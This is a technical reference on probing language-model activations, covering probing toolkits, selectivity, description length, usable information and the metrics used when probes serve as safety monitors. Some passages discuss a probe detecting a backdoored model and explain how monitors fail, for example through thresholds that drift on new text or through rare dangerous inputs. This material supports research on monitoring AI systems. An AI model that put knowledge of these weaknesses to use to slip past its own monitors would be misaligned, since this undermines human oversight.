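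With examples that DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote from the detailed instructions, probes for high-stakes situations scored an AUROC of 0.93 with 590 examples and 0.91 with 80. Probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction also scored 0.93 with 590 examples, but only 0.72 with 80. A toolkit that used 80 examples for both properties would therefore make high-stakes situations look much easier to read than instruction-following, when most of the difference comes from how much data each one needs.

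### Older and newer toolkits

The *diagNNose* library (Jumelet, 2020) covers more of the experiment than Probe-Ably. It extracts the activations itself, from both transformers and recurrent networks, which read one token at a time. For recurrent networks, it can also extract the gates that control what the network keeps in memory. To repeat an analysis on another model, users only need to change the model's name in a JSON file.

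diagNNose trains probes and control tasks, but its case study uses neither. Jumelet compared the probabilities that four language models give to correct and incorrect verb forms, and then calculated how much each input word contributed to the prediction. The study demonstrates the shared interface for models and leaves the probing part untested.

The *NeuroX Toolkit* also extracts activations and trains linear probes on them, with a focus on individual neurons. Interpreto does not yet include supervised probes, which Poché and colleagues list as planned, and *sae-probes* is mainly a benchmark for sparse autoencoders.

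Two packages are called probelab. Alex Serrano's (2026) package, `probelab` on PyPI, trains probes on activations from almost any source, including saved arrays. The other, `probelab-py` on PyPI, is the linear-only library from the first section of this reference. It loads the model, extracts the activations, trains a probe at each layer and can then test whether the probe's direction affects the model's behaviour. A paper that used "probelab" should give the package name and version.

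Tuberlens is a 2025 library by Blandfort, McKenzie, Pawar and Bankes for training and evaluating probes. All four also worked on *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). The probes in that paper, trained on Llama-3.3-70B, detected high-stakes interactions about as well as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using much less compute.

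| Toolkit | Takes in | Probes and scores | Default or typical use | Version and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Probe-Ably* | Files of activations and labels | Linear probes and perceptrons; accuracy, loss, selectivity | Many configurations, random control labels | From 2021; built for PyTorch |
| diagNNose | Texts and a model | Probes with control tasks | Settings in a JSON file | From 2020; needs torchtext, which is no longer in development |
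| *NeuroX Toolkit* | Texts and a model | Linear probes, analysis of neurons | Linear probes on extracted activations | 22 open issues and no formal releases on GitHub |
| *lmprobe* | Prompts and a model, or saved activations | Eight built-in classifiers, or any from scikit-learn; accuracy, F1, precision, recall, AUROC | Middle third of the layers, last token, logistic regression | 0.10.3; needs Python 3.10 or later |
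| *probekit* | Arrays of activations | Logistic regression, elastic net, difference in means; validation accuracy | Linear probe with a score threshold of 0 | 0.4.0 |
| `probelab` | Activations from any source | Logistic regression and attention probes; AUROC, recall at a fixed false-alarm rate | Average over tokens, logistic regression | Released by 2026, with automated tests |
| `probelab-py` | Labelled texts and a model | Difference in means and logistic regression; accuracy, effect on behaviour | One probe per layer | 0.1.0 |
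| Tuberlens | Activations for every token | Includes a linear probe with weighted tokens | One layer in Checkervarty's study | From 2025; in use in 2026 |

A version number is only a rough guide to maintenance. lmprobe, probekit and probelab-py have version numbers below 1.0, which by convention means that their interfaces may still change, so someone starting a long project with one of them should pin the version. diagNNose's own code may not change, but the libraries it depends on have, so a user may need to install versions of those libraries from 2020 to run it.

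### From comparing representations to building detectors

Researchers use Probe-Ably to find out which layer or model makes a property easier to read, and they can delete the individual probes once they have the curves. With lmprobe, the goal is the fitted classifier itself, which the user trains, saves and runs on new prompts. The documented purpose of lmprobe is safety monitoring. Checkervarty describes the same change across the field, from using linear probes for analysis to using them to monitor running models.

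The newer designs mostly dropped the complexity measure. For instance, the probe template in lczerolens, a library for chess-playing networks, requires only `train` and `predict`. tdhook's *Linear Probing* accepts any classifier and any scoring function, but a function such as accuracy scores one probe's predictions without comparing them with those of a matching control probe. The closest equivalent to the control task in lmprobe is an optional baseline that trains on shuffled labels.

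These omissions are reasonable for a monitor. If a complex probe catches more dangerous requests on realistic new data, its operator has little reason to care how much of that performance comes from the probe and how much from the model's representations. The distinction matters when a researcher uses the score to claim that one model encodes a property better than another. The package's output looks the same for both uses.

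But newer toolkits have features that Probe-Ably lacks. lmprobe can train on one vector per text and then score every token of a new text, which helps find the passage that triggered an alarm. Serrano's probelab reports recall at a fixed false-positive rate. For a rate of 1%, this is the share of dangerous texts that the probe catches when its threshold is set to flag one in a hundred harmless texts.

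This score needs a large test set. The test set in the example on the project's page has 16 negative examples, so one false alarm gives a rate of 6.25%, and a limit of 1% allows none. The limit allows one false alarm only if there are at least 100 negative examples. The example uses random numbers in place of activations because it only illustrates the code, but a researcher who copies it with a small dataset will get a very unstable score.

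`probelab-py` adds a causal test. It trains a probe at each layer and ranks the layers by accuracy on the validation data. Then, for each probe, it removes the probe's direction from the activations at every layer while the model generates answers. A scoring function compares these answers with the model's normal ones. For refusal, another language model judges whether each answer is a refusal, so the result depends partly on that judge. The layer whose direction changes the refusal rate most comes first in the new ranking. This can reverse the order of two layers, since the more accurate probe's direction may have little effect on behaviour.

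Researchers can rebuild part of Probe-Ably's comparison with newer software. probekit can fit elastic-net probes, whose penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, at a series of penalty strengths. It saves time by starting each fit from the previous solution. The researcher still has to calculate each probe's complexity, repeat the series with control labels and match each probe with its control counterpart.

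### One vector and one label per example

Nearly all these toolkits expect a table in which each example has one vector and one label. lczerolens checks for this in one type of probe, requiring a two-dimensional array and equal numbers of activations and labels. The format suits properties such as the language of a text or the part of speech of a word. Other properties must be converted to fit it, and the conversion can affect the result.

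Relations between words are one example. To test whether a noun and a verb agree in number, the researcher can join their activations h₁ and h₂ into one long vector. A linear probe then computes

w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + b,

which gives each word a separate score and adds the two. Suppose it can read the number of each word perfectly, as x for the noun and y for the verb, with +1 for plural and −1 for singular. To detect agreement, ax + cy + b must be positive for (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Adding those two cases gives 2b > 0. It must also be negative for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and adding those gives 2b < 0. No choice of a, b and c can satisfy both conditions.

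The probe therefore fails even though both activations encode number perfectly. A probe that multiplies the two vectors can succeed, using the score h₁ᵀBh₂ + b with a learned matrix B. In Probe-Ably, the user could add it as a new probe that splits the long vector back into halves. Probing for a whole sentence's parse tree is harder still, because the correct answer is a structure instead of a single label.

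Properties of individual tokens fit the format if each token gets its own row. Fifty texts of 200 tokens then give 10,000 rows, but a random split puts tokens from the same text into both the training and test sets. The probe can then score well by recognising the texts. A table of vectors and labels does not record which rows belong together, so the researcher has to keep that information and split by text. The code-security study used grouped cross-validation, which keeps related examples on the same side of each split.

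Treating a numerical property as a set of separate classes can also lose information. For example, if a word's true depth in a parse tree is 5, predictions of 4 and 1 count as equally wrong in classification. lmprobe has a regression option that avoids this, whereas Probe-Ably's built-in loss and accuracy assume separate classes.

Some probes need more than one vector per example. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, every type of probe except one reduces a text to a single vector before scoring it. The exception is the attention probe, which computes

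softmax(Aθ_q)ᵀ Aθ_v,

where A has one row per token. The vector θ_v gives each token a score, and θ_q determines how much weight that score gets. For its own version, EleutherAI's *Attention Probes* starts the part that sets the weights at zero. All tokens then have equal weight at first, so training begins with a plain average and moves away from it if some tokens prove more useful.

The probe that Checkervarty took from Tuberlens also scores each token, then combines the scores with a softmax-weighted average. In the earlier example of 200 tokens, one scored 10 and the others −1. If the weights are the softmax of the scores, the result is about 9.96, close to the maximum, while the plain average is −0.945. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro let the probe select from all tokens at all layers. Both probes need unpooled activations.

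NeuroSurgeon's subnetwork probes cannot be trained on saved activations alone. The toolkit trains each probe together with a mask that switches off parts of the network, to find a smaller network that still encodes the property. The activations change as the mask changes, so the toolkit has to run the network throughout training.

### Defaults and unreported decisions

Defaults save users from making choices, but they also make those choices easy to leave out of a paper. The introductory example in *lmprobe* sets the layer to 16. A user who omits this argument gets the middle third of the layers, joined into one vector. For Llama-3.1 8B, that is 10 or 11 layers, so the probe receives more than 40,000 numbers per text instead of 4,096. Two papers could both report "a logistic regression probe trained with lmprobe" on the same model, yet one probe could have ten times as many weights as the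 other.

lmprobe's default of using only the last token may also lower the score. EleutherAI cites a finding by McKenzie and colleagues that last-token probes did worse than probes that combined the tokens in any of the ways they tried. The code-security study included the last token among its four options, and cross-validation did not select it for any of the five models. It chose the maximum over all tokens or a maximum over windows of 16 tokens.

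The search also selected the strongest penalty tested for all five models in that study, C = 0.01 in scikit-learn. Smaller values of C mean stronger penalties, and the default is 1, so the selected penalty was 100 times the default. Since 0.01 was the smallest value tested, an even stronger penalty might have worked better. Using only the default would have hidden both this difference and the possibility of further improvement.

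Some defaults depend on the data. In its automatic mode, *probekit* defaults to its own PyTorch solver if the activations are PyTorch tensors. Converting the same activations to another type of array can therefore change which solver fits the probe. The two solvers should give similar results if both run to completion, but a researcher who sees a small discrepancy between two runs might not think to check which solver each one used.

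Even a simple probe involves many choices. Checkervarty's paper lists the model, the layer, the pooling method, the optimiser, the learning rate, the weight penalty, the batch size, the maximum number of passes, the early-stopping rule and the length limit of 1,024 tokens. The length limit would be easy to overlook, but it means the probe cannot detect anything after that point in a conversation.

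Probe-Ably and diagNNose keep such settings in a file that researchers can publish with their results, though Probe-Ably's file gives only the location of the activations, not the details of their extraction. In most newer libraries, the settings are arguments in a Python script. If a researcher omits an argument, the library uses a default value that the script doesn't record and that may change between versions. Krnel-graph, a toolbox that trains linear probes on cached activations, tracks how each result was produced. With other libraries, researchers can save every setting before a run, including the defaults, and publish the list with the library's version number.

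## Choosing metrics for probe results

Most probing studies report accuracy, the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly. Accuracy depends on the activations, but also on how common each label is, how flexible the probe is and how much training data it had. Other metrics separate some of these influences. They measure different things, so researchers need to decide what they want to know before choosing one.

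### Why accuracy can mislead

A probe can score well because one label is very common. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), Li, Cotterell and Sachan trained a linear probe on GPT-2's activations to predict whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The probe was right 81.21% of the time, but 78.33% of the test pairs had the same label, so always guessing that label would have scored within three points of the probe.

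The words alone can be enough to predict most of the labels. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) predicted English parts of speech with a lookup table built from the training labels, without any activations. The table was right for 86% of the test words.

High probe accuracy leaves little room for differences between networks. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a language model with two BiLSTM layers on top of its word vectors. Linear probes for part of speech scored 97.2% on the first layer, 96.6% on the second, and 96.3% on a version whose BiLSTM had random weights. By this measure, training improved the second layer by only 0.3 points.

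Small differences between probe scores can depend on the random seed. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) report that a probe scored 97.48% on ELMo's first layer and 97.31% on its second with one seed, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to find out how much of a high score comes from the probe's own learning. For part of speech, they give each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) one of the 45 tags at random, so a probe can learn the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The formula for selectivity is

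selectivity = accuracy on the target property − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a linear probe scores 0.90 on the property and 0.60 on the control task, so its selectivity is 0.30. A larger probe scores 0.92 and 0.85, so its selectivity is 0.07. The larger probe gains 2 points on the real labels but 25 on the random ones, so its small lead on the property may come from memorising words.

Hewitt and Liang found this pattern on ELMo's first layer:

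| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and more than tripled selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not help, and with two hidden layers it reduced selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4. Training on fewer sentences increased selectivity for part of speech, which suggests that part-of-speech tagging takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of arbitrary word labels.

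Selectivity is hard to compare across studies because it depends on many settings. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) probed the language model RoBERTa with a multi-layer probe and report 96% on part of speech and 63% on the control task. The resulting selectivity of 33 equals that of the best linear probe in the table. But they used 17 tags instead of 45, and they trained the control probe for only as many steps as the real task had taken, which may have left it less time to memorise.

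Comparing selectivity across properties is also risky. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo to find the word that each word depends on in the grammar of the sentence. Their control task for this property gives each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. Memorising one of three rules per word is easier than memorising one of 45 tags, so the negative selectivity does not show that ELMo lacks syntax.

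### One name for two quantities

"Selectivity" can refer to different quantities, depending on how the researcher assigns the random labels. If each example gets its own random label, as in the automatic control tasks of Ferreira and colleagues, the control score stays near chance no matter how much the probe memorises.

Using a fresh random label for each example can reverse a comparison between probes. Suppose the property in the worked example has two equally common classes. Both probes then score about 0.50 on the control task, so the linear probe's selectivity becomes 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and the larger probe's becomes 0.92 − 0.50 = 0.42. The larger probe now looks slightly more selective, even though it memorises far more.

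| How the random labels work | Where the researcher scores the control | What a high control score shows | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed label per word type | Unseen text | The probe can recognise words and memorise their labels | Hewitt and Liang; Starace and colleagues; Li and colleagues; Probe-Ably's case study |
| A fresh label per example | Unseen examples | Probably an error, such as the same rows in both sets | Probe-Ably's automatic labels |
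| Real labels shuffled across tokens | Training data | The probe can memorise arbitrary labels | Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues |

Shuffling the labels across examples, as lmprobe's optional baseline does, also gives a chance-level score on unseen data. Definitions in the literature can be too loose to show which version a paper used. For instance, the survey by Barez and colleagues lists control baselines among its standards for probing research and defines a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs.

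The fixed-label version suits properties of words, because words recur. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply the idea to properties of whole sentences. Few sentences occur twice, so a probe can rarely reuse a memorised label. Researchers can instead measure how well the probe fits shuffled labels on its training data. This needs many more examples than the probe has parameters, since otherwise even a linear probe may fit all the shuffled labels.

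A paper that reports selectivity should state what the random labels were assigned to, how they were drawn, and which data the control score was computed on. Reporting the task and control accuracies along with their difference also helps, because a selectivity of 0.10 could come from 0.95 and 0.85 or from 0.60 and 0.50.

### Control accuracy also depends on the activations

Hewitt and Liang's control task uses random labels, so their method assumes that only the probe can learn it. Li and colleagues tested this assumption by running the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. If control accuracy reflected only the probe, it would be the same for both models.

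One study compared a linear probe and a multi-layer probe with prompting, which adds no classifier. For prompting, the researchers put the sentence and the word to be tagged in a prompt, and trained a prefix of 200 vectors to steer the frozen model towards outputting the right tag.

| Method | Part of speech, trained GPT-2 (%) | Control, trained GPT-2 (%) | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 | Control, random weights (%) |
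|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 35.76 |
| Multi-layer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 7.66 |

Control accuracy dropped sharply for all three methods when the weights were random. The two ways of checking a probe also give conflicting results for prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it learns the most by itself. But on the random network it scores only 13.14% for the real parts of speech, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag and far below the multi-layer probe's 47.89%, which suggests that it learns the least.

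Hewitt and Liang's results also show that control accuracy depends on the activations. The same linear probe has a control accuracy (accuracy minus selectivity) of 75.7% on the BiLSTM with random weights, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. They attribute the differences to how easily a probe can recognise the word. Word identity stays easy to read in the random BiLSTM because its input is still ELMo's trained word vectors, but is harder to read at ELMo's second layer.

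On this reading, selectivity compares how easily a probe can read the property with how easily it can read which word is present. It is most useful for choosing between probes on the same activations. When the activations differ, higher selectivity can mean that the property is easier to read, or only that the word is harder to identify. For example, ELMo's second layer has a selectivity of 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first, but its part-of-speech accuracy is 0.6 points lower, so the extra selectivity comes entirely from a lower control score.

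Researchers also disagree about whether memorisation is a fault. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out that people learn words partly by memorising them, so a good account of linguistic knowledge should not penalise it. They also object that the control task removes ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table that guesses the most common label for new words. If 3% of the test words are new and this guess is right for a tenth of them, the table scores 97.3% without learning anything about language.

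Hewitt and Liang's multi-layer probe often labelled singular names ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in a company's name. Their linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe combined separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" that the network did not combine. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues reply that the larger probe makes fewer errors overall, so it is less likely to misrepresent what the network encodes. A simple probe seems better for studying how a network organises information, and a powerful one for finding out whether the information is there.

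### Description length

Voita and Titov measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its score. Suppose Alice has the activations and labels for a dataset, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 0.014 bits when p is 0.99, 1 bit when p is 0.5, and 6.6 bits when p is 0.01.

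Bob does not have a trained probe at the start, so the full cost must include the cost of learning one. In online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. For the first block, she uses a code that treats all K classes as equally likely. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block. The total is

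L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on blocks 1 to i. Compression is the cost of sending all n labels with the equal-probability code, divided by L:

compression = n log₂ K / L.

Suppose Alice sends 1,000 labels for a property with two classes:

| Block | Labels | Cost (bits) | Bits per label |
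|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 200 | 80 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 600 | 180 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 420 | 0.42 |

The equal-probability code needs 1,000 bits, so the compression is 1,000/420 ≈ 2.4. If another layer needed the same number of bits for the last block but 90 for the second and 150 for the third, its total would be 520 bits and its compression 1.9. The two probes would reach the same quality, but the one for the other layer would need more examples.

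Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's control task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| Layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Online code, real / control (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First BiLSTM layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second BiLSTM layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, yet the random labels took 75% more bits to encode because the probe needed far more data to learn them. When ten probe sizes were tested on these vectors, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight cases, but description length was always shorter for the real ones. The order of the two BiLSTM layers changed between seeds when they were ranked by accuracy, but stayed the same when they were ranked by description length.

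Online coding is easy to add to a toolkit because it uses ordinary probes. Voita and Titov split the data into 11 blocks, with each new block roughly doubling the total so far, which requires ten training runs. The ten training sets add up to about the size of the full dataset, so online coding adds roughly as much computation as training one more probe on all the data.

They also tried a variational code, whose length explicitly includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights as well as the labels. The number of bits for the weights depends on a prior, which is an assumption about which weights are likely. Training with this code also removes units that the probe does not need. For the word vectors, the probe for real labels kept 33 and 49 units in the last two layers of its network, while the probe for random labels kept 214 and 137. Both codes ranked the probed model's layers in the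 same order. However, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues warn that a researcher can favor one probe over another by choosing a suitable prior.

Compression can be high simply because the classes are unbalanced. If 90% of the labels belong to one class, a code based only on class frequencies needs 0.47 bits per label, which gives a compression of 2.1 without any probe. A probe that reached 2.4 would be a modest improvement, though the same score would be a large improvement for a balanced property. Researchers should therefore also report the length of this frequency-based code.

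Description length also depends on the type of probe, the block sizes and the amount of data. Confident errors add many bits to the code, so a flexible probe that overfits the first small blocks can get a long code even if its final accuracy is excellent. The metric therefore measures how quickly a particular kind of probe learns the property from these activations. Belinkov cites evidence that description length has some connection with a network's behaviour. Lovering and colleagues found that networks tended to make predictions consistent with a property when it had a short description length. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses the method.

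### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues argue that no single probe can represent the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They train many probes and plot accuracy against complexity. For a linear probe with weight matrix W, they measure complexity with the nuclear norm,

‖W‖\* = σ₁ + σ₂ + … ,

where the σs are the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input along different directions. A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0 has a nuclear norm of 4 and a rank of 2, since rank counts the values that are not zero. The researchers add λ‖W‖\* to the training loss and vary λ, so a larger λ gives a simpler probe. Rank is a coarser measure because it takes only whole-number values. For a two-class probe with a single direction w, it is always 1, while the nuclear norm equals the length of w.

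A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier. If one layer's frontier lies above another's everywhere, the property is easier to read from the first layer at every level of probe complexity. If the frontiers cross, which layer is easier to read from depends on the level chosen.

The Pareto hypervolume reduces the frontier to one number, the area beneath it. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1. On layer A, one probe reaches an accuracy of 0.70 at complexity 0.2 and another reaches 0.90 at 0.6. The area is

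0.4 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.64.

On layer B, the accuracies at the same complexities are 0.50 and 0.92, which gives a hypervolume of 0.57. Layer A has the larger hypervolume, although layer B has the most accurate probe. The hypervolume depends on the range of complexity the researcher chooses, and Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues advise against reporting it without the curves.

They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, and with one-hot vectors, which only identify the word. For part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors together gave higher accuracy than BERT at every level of probe complexity. They conclude that part of speech is too easy a task, because the word alone usually determines the answer.

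The results changed when the probes had to predict each sentence's full parse tree. The researchers measured complexity as the share of shuffled labels that the probe could memorise. In English, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. In Marathi, BERT's 0.25 was still slightly below fastText's 0.27. So if two networks score similarly on several metrics, probing for a harder property may be more informative than trying another metric.

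The nuclear norm, like a penalty on large weights, requires activations on a common scale, because larger activations allow smaller weights. Measuring a probe's complexity by how much it memorises is less sensitive to scale and allows comparisons between linear and multi-layer probes. But this measure also uses the activations, so Li and colleagues' objection applies here too, as a probe may memorise more from one model than from another.

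### Can a representation contain more information than its input?

Researchers often describe probing as measuring how much information about a property the activations contain. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues took this literally. In information theory, the amount that activations h reveal about a property z is the mutual information

I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h),

where H(z) is the uncertainty about z in bits and H(z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's average cost in bits per label is at least H(z | h), so H(z) minus this cost gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The best probe gives the tightest bound. If the aim is to measure information, researchers should therefore use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

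But mutual information cannot increase when a network processes its input. If different sentences s always give different activations f(s), it cannot decrease either, because someone could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence:

I(z; s) ≥ I(z; f(s)) ≥ I(z; f⁻¹(f(s))) = I(z; s).

Because BERT gives different sentences different activations, its activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. The same is true of a network with random weights, as long as it also gives different sentences different activations. A perfect probe would therefore score the same on both networks, and its score would measure a property of the language rather than of the network.

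Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues therefore proposed measuring a gain relative to a control function c, which removes something from the activations:

gain = I(z; h) − I(z; c(h)).

In their experiments, c replaces the activation with a fixed vector for the word, so the gain measures how much the context helps. For English parts of speech, the remaining uncertainty was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original 3.61 bits. The gain over fastText was positive in only five of the eleven languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, the gain was positive in all eleven but never exceeded about 12%.

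For Turkish parts of speech, the estimated gain was −0.13 bits, although a true gain cannot be negative. The probe learned less well from BERT's vectors than from fastText's with the data available. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), by Zhu and Rudzicz, shows that the error in an estimated gain is the difference between how far the two probes fall short of perfect prediction, so the estimate is accurate if both fall short by the same amount. Belinkov reports that they also found control functions and control tasks to be almost equivalent ways of choosing a probe.

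Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues recommend studying how easily a probe can extract information instead of how much information a representation contains. This is a good way to interpret the metrics in the previous sections, since description length measures how much data a probe needs and a complexity curve measures how flexible the probe has to be. Both remain useful for comparing two networks that contain the same information.

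### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define information in a way that accounts for the observer's computational limits. They give the example of an encrypted message. By the usual definition, it contains as much information as the original because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, even though it is useless to anyone else.

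Let V be the set of predictors that the observer may use, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the average cost in bits for the best member of V:

H_V(z | h) = min over g in V of the average of −log₂ g(z | h).

The usable information is the reduction from the uncertainty without the activations:

I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h).

V-information measures how much information about a property z the predictors in a set V can use from a representation. If V contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it measures what linear probes can use. For a property with two equally common classes, H_V(z), the entropy without access to the representation, is 1 bit. If a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits per label on a large test set, linear probes can use at least 0.6 bits per label.

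The earlier example of noun–verb agreement shows how much the probe family V matters. If the four combinations of singular and plural are equally common, a linear probe on the joined vectors can do no better than guess. The usable information about agreement is 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit for probes that multiply the two vectors.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow as a network processes its input. This gives a precise meaning to Alain and Bengio's finding that linear probes become more accurate in deeper layers of an image classifier, even though those layers add no information about the image.

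Xu and colleagues also prove that researchers can estimate usable information reliably if V is not too complex. The error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. Estimates of ordinary mutual information are known to be unreliable for vectors with many dimensions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) cites this difficulty as one reason to compare representations using usable information.

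Usable information concerns the best probe in V, however many examples it takes to find, while description length is greater when a good probe takes more examples to find. In the example with 1,000 labels, the last block took 0.3 bits per label, which suggests that about 0.7 bits are usable. The average over all the blocks was 0.42 bits per label, because the early labels took more bits to encode.

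The result always depends on V, the family of allowed probes, so two studies can disagree because one used linear probes and the other multi-layer ones. Nobody knows which V matches the computations that later layers can perform, which is a problem for researchers who want to know what information those layers could use.

### Metrics for monitoring

A probe used as a monitor flags inputs that score above a threshold. Its operator wants high recall (also called the true-positive rate), which is the share of dangerous inputs flagged, and a low false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs flagged. Both rates depend on the threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. An AUROC of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect separation.

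AUROC does not require a threshold, so it suits early comparisons between probes. In the backdoor example from Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of over 99%, although its training data did not include the backdoor's trigger or the harmful behaviour. The training data consisted of short dialogues, such as ones in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked if it is doing something dangerous.

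AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. Suppose 90% of dangerous inputs score above every harmless input on probe A, and the other 10% score below every harmless input. Its AUROC is 0.90. On probe B, every dangerous input scores above 95% of the harmless inputs but below the other 5%, for an AUROC of 0.95. If the operator can accept false alarms on only 1% of harmless inputs, probe A catches 90% of the dangerous ones and probe B catches none.

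Recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%, captures this difference. The right false-positive rate depends on how many alarms people or a second classifier can check.

Class balance matters because dangerous inputs are usually rare. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On a test set with 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 harmless requests, it raises 900 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alarms are correct. Now suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous in real use. Out of a million requests, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the same recall, about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

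If only one input in 10,000 is dangerous, accuracy is a poor guide, because a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.99% of the time. Recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC do not change with the share of dangerous inputs, as long as the inputs within each class stay similar. Researchers can therefore measure all three on a balanced test set, then combine the first two with the expected share of dangerous inputs to estimate what fraction of alarms will be correct.

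AUROC can also hide the fact that a threshold no longer works on new data. If every score rises by the same amount on a new kind of text, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold chosen on the old text will produce more false alarms. To test a monitor for deployment, researchers need to fix the threshold on one dataset and measure recall and false alarms on another.

### Matching the metric to the question

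A study can report several of these metrics together. The Holmes benchmark, for example, gives averages for both selectivity and compression.

| Question | Metric | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the probe right on similar data? | Accuracy | The score for always giving the commonest label |
| Which of several probes relies least on memorising words? | Selectivity, with one random label per word type | Both accuracies and the number of labels |
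| How many arbitrary labels can the probe memorise? | Training accuracy on shuffled labels | The number of training examples |
| How quickly does a probe learn the property from these activations? | Description length or compression | Block sizes and the cost of a code based on class frequencies |
| Does one layer stay ahead for both simple and flexible probes? | Accuracy plotted against complexity, with the hypervolume | The measure of complexity, its range and the scale of the activations |
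| How much can a given kind of probe predict from the activations? | Usable information | The set of probes allowed |
| How much does context add to the word itself? | Gain over a control function | The remaining uncertainty for both probes |
| How well does a monitor rank dangerous inputs above harmless ones? | AUROC | The source of both kinds of input |
| How many dangerous inputs will a monitor catch? | Recall at a fixed false-positive rate | The number of harmless test inputs and the expected share of dangerous ones |

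## Building and using a standard set of probing experiments

A metric scores one probe on one property. To compare many models on many properties, researchers use an experiment set, which runs the same probing experiments on every model. It fixes:

- the datasets and their labels
- the split into training, validation and test data
- the layer, and the way several tokens become one vector
- the probe and its training settings
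- the number of random seeds
- the score for each dataset
- the rule for combining those scores.

If a set leaves one of these unspecified, two groups can run it on the same model and get different results. Even the combining rule can determine which model ranks first.

### SentEval's ten tasks

The singular-or-plural task from the first section is one of ten that Conneau and colleagues published in 2018. The tasks come with SentEval, a toolkit for evaluating sentence encoders, and are an early example of a shared set of probing experiments.

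| Kind | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length, in six ranges; which of 1,000 words the sentence contains |
| Syntax | Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places; depth of the parse tree; sequence of phrases at the top of the tree |
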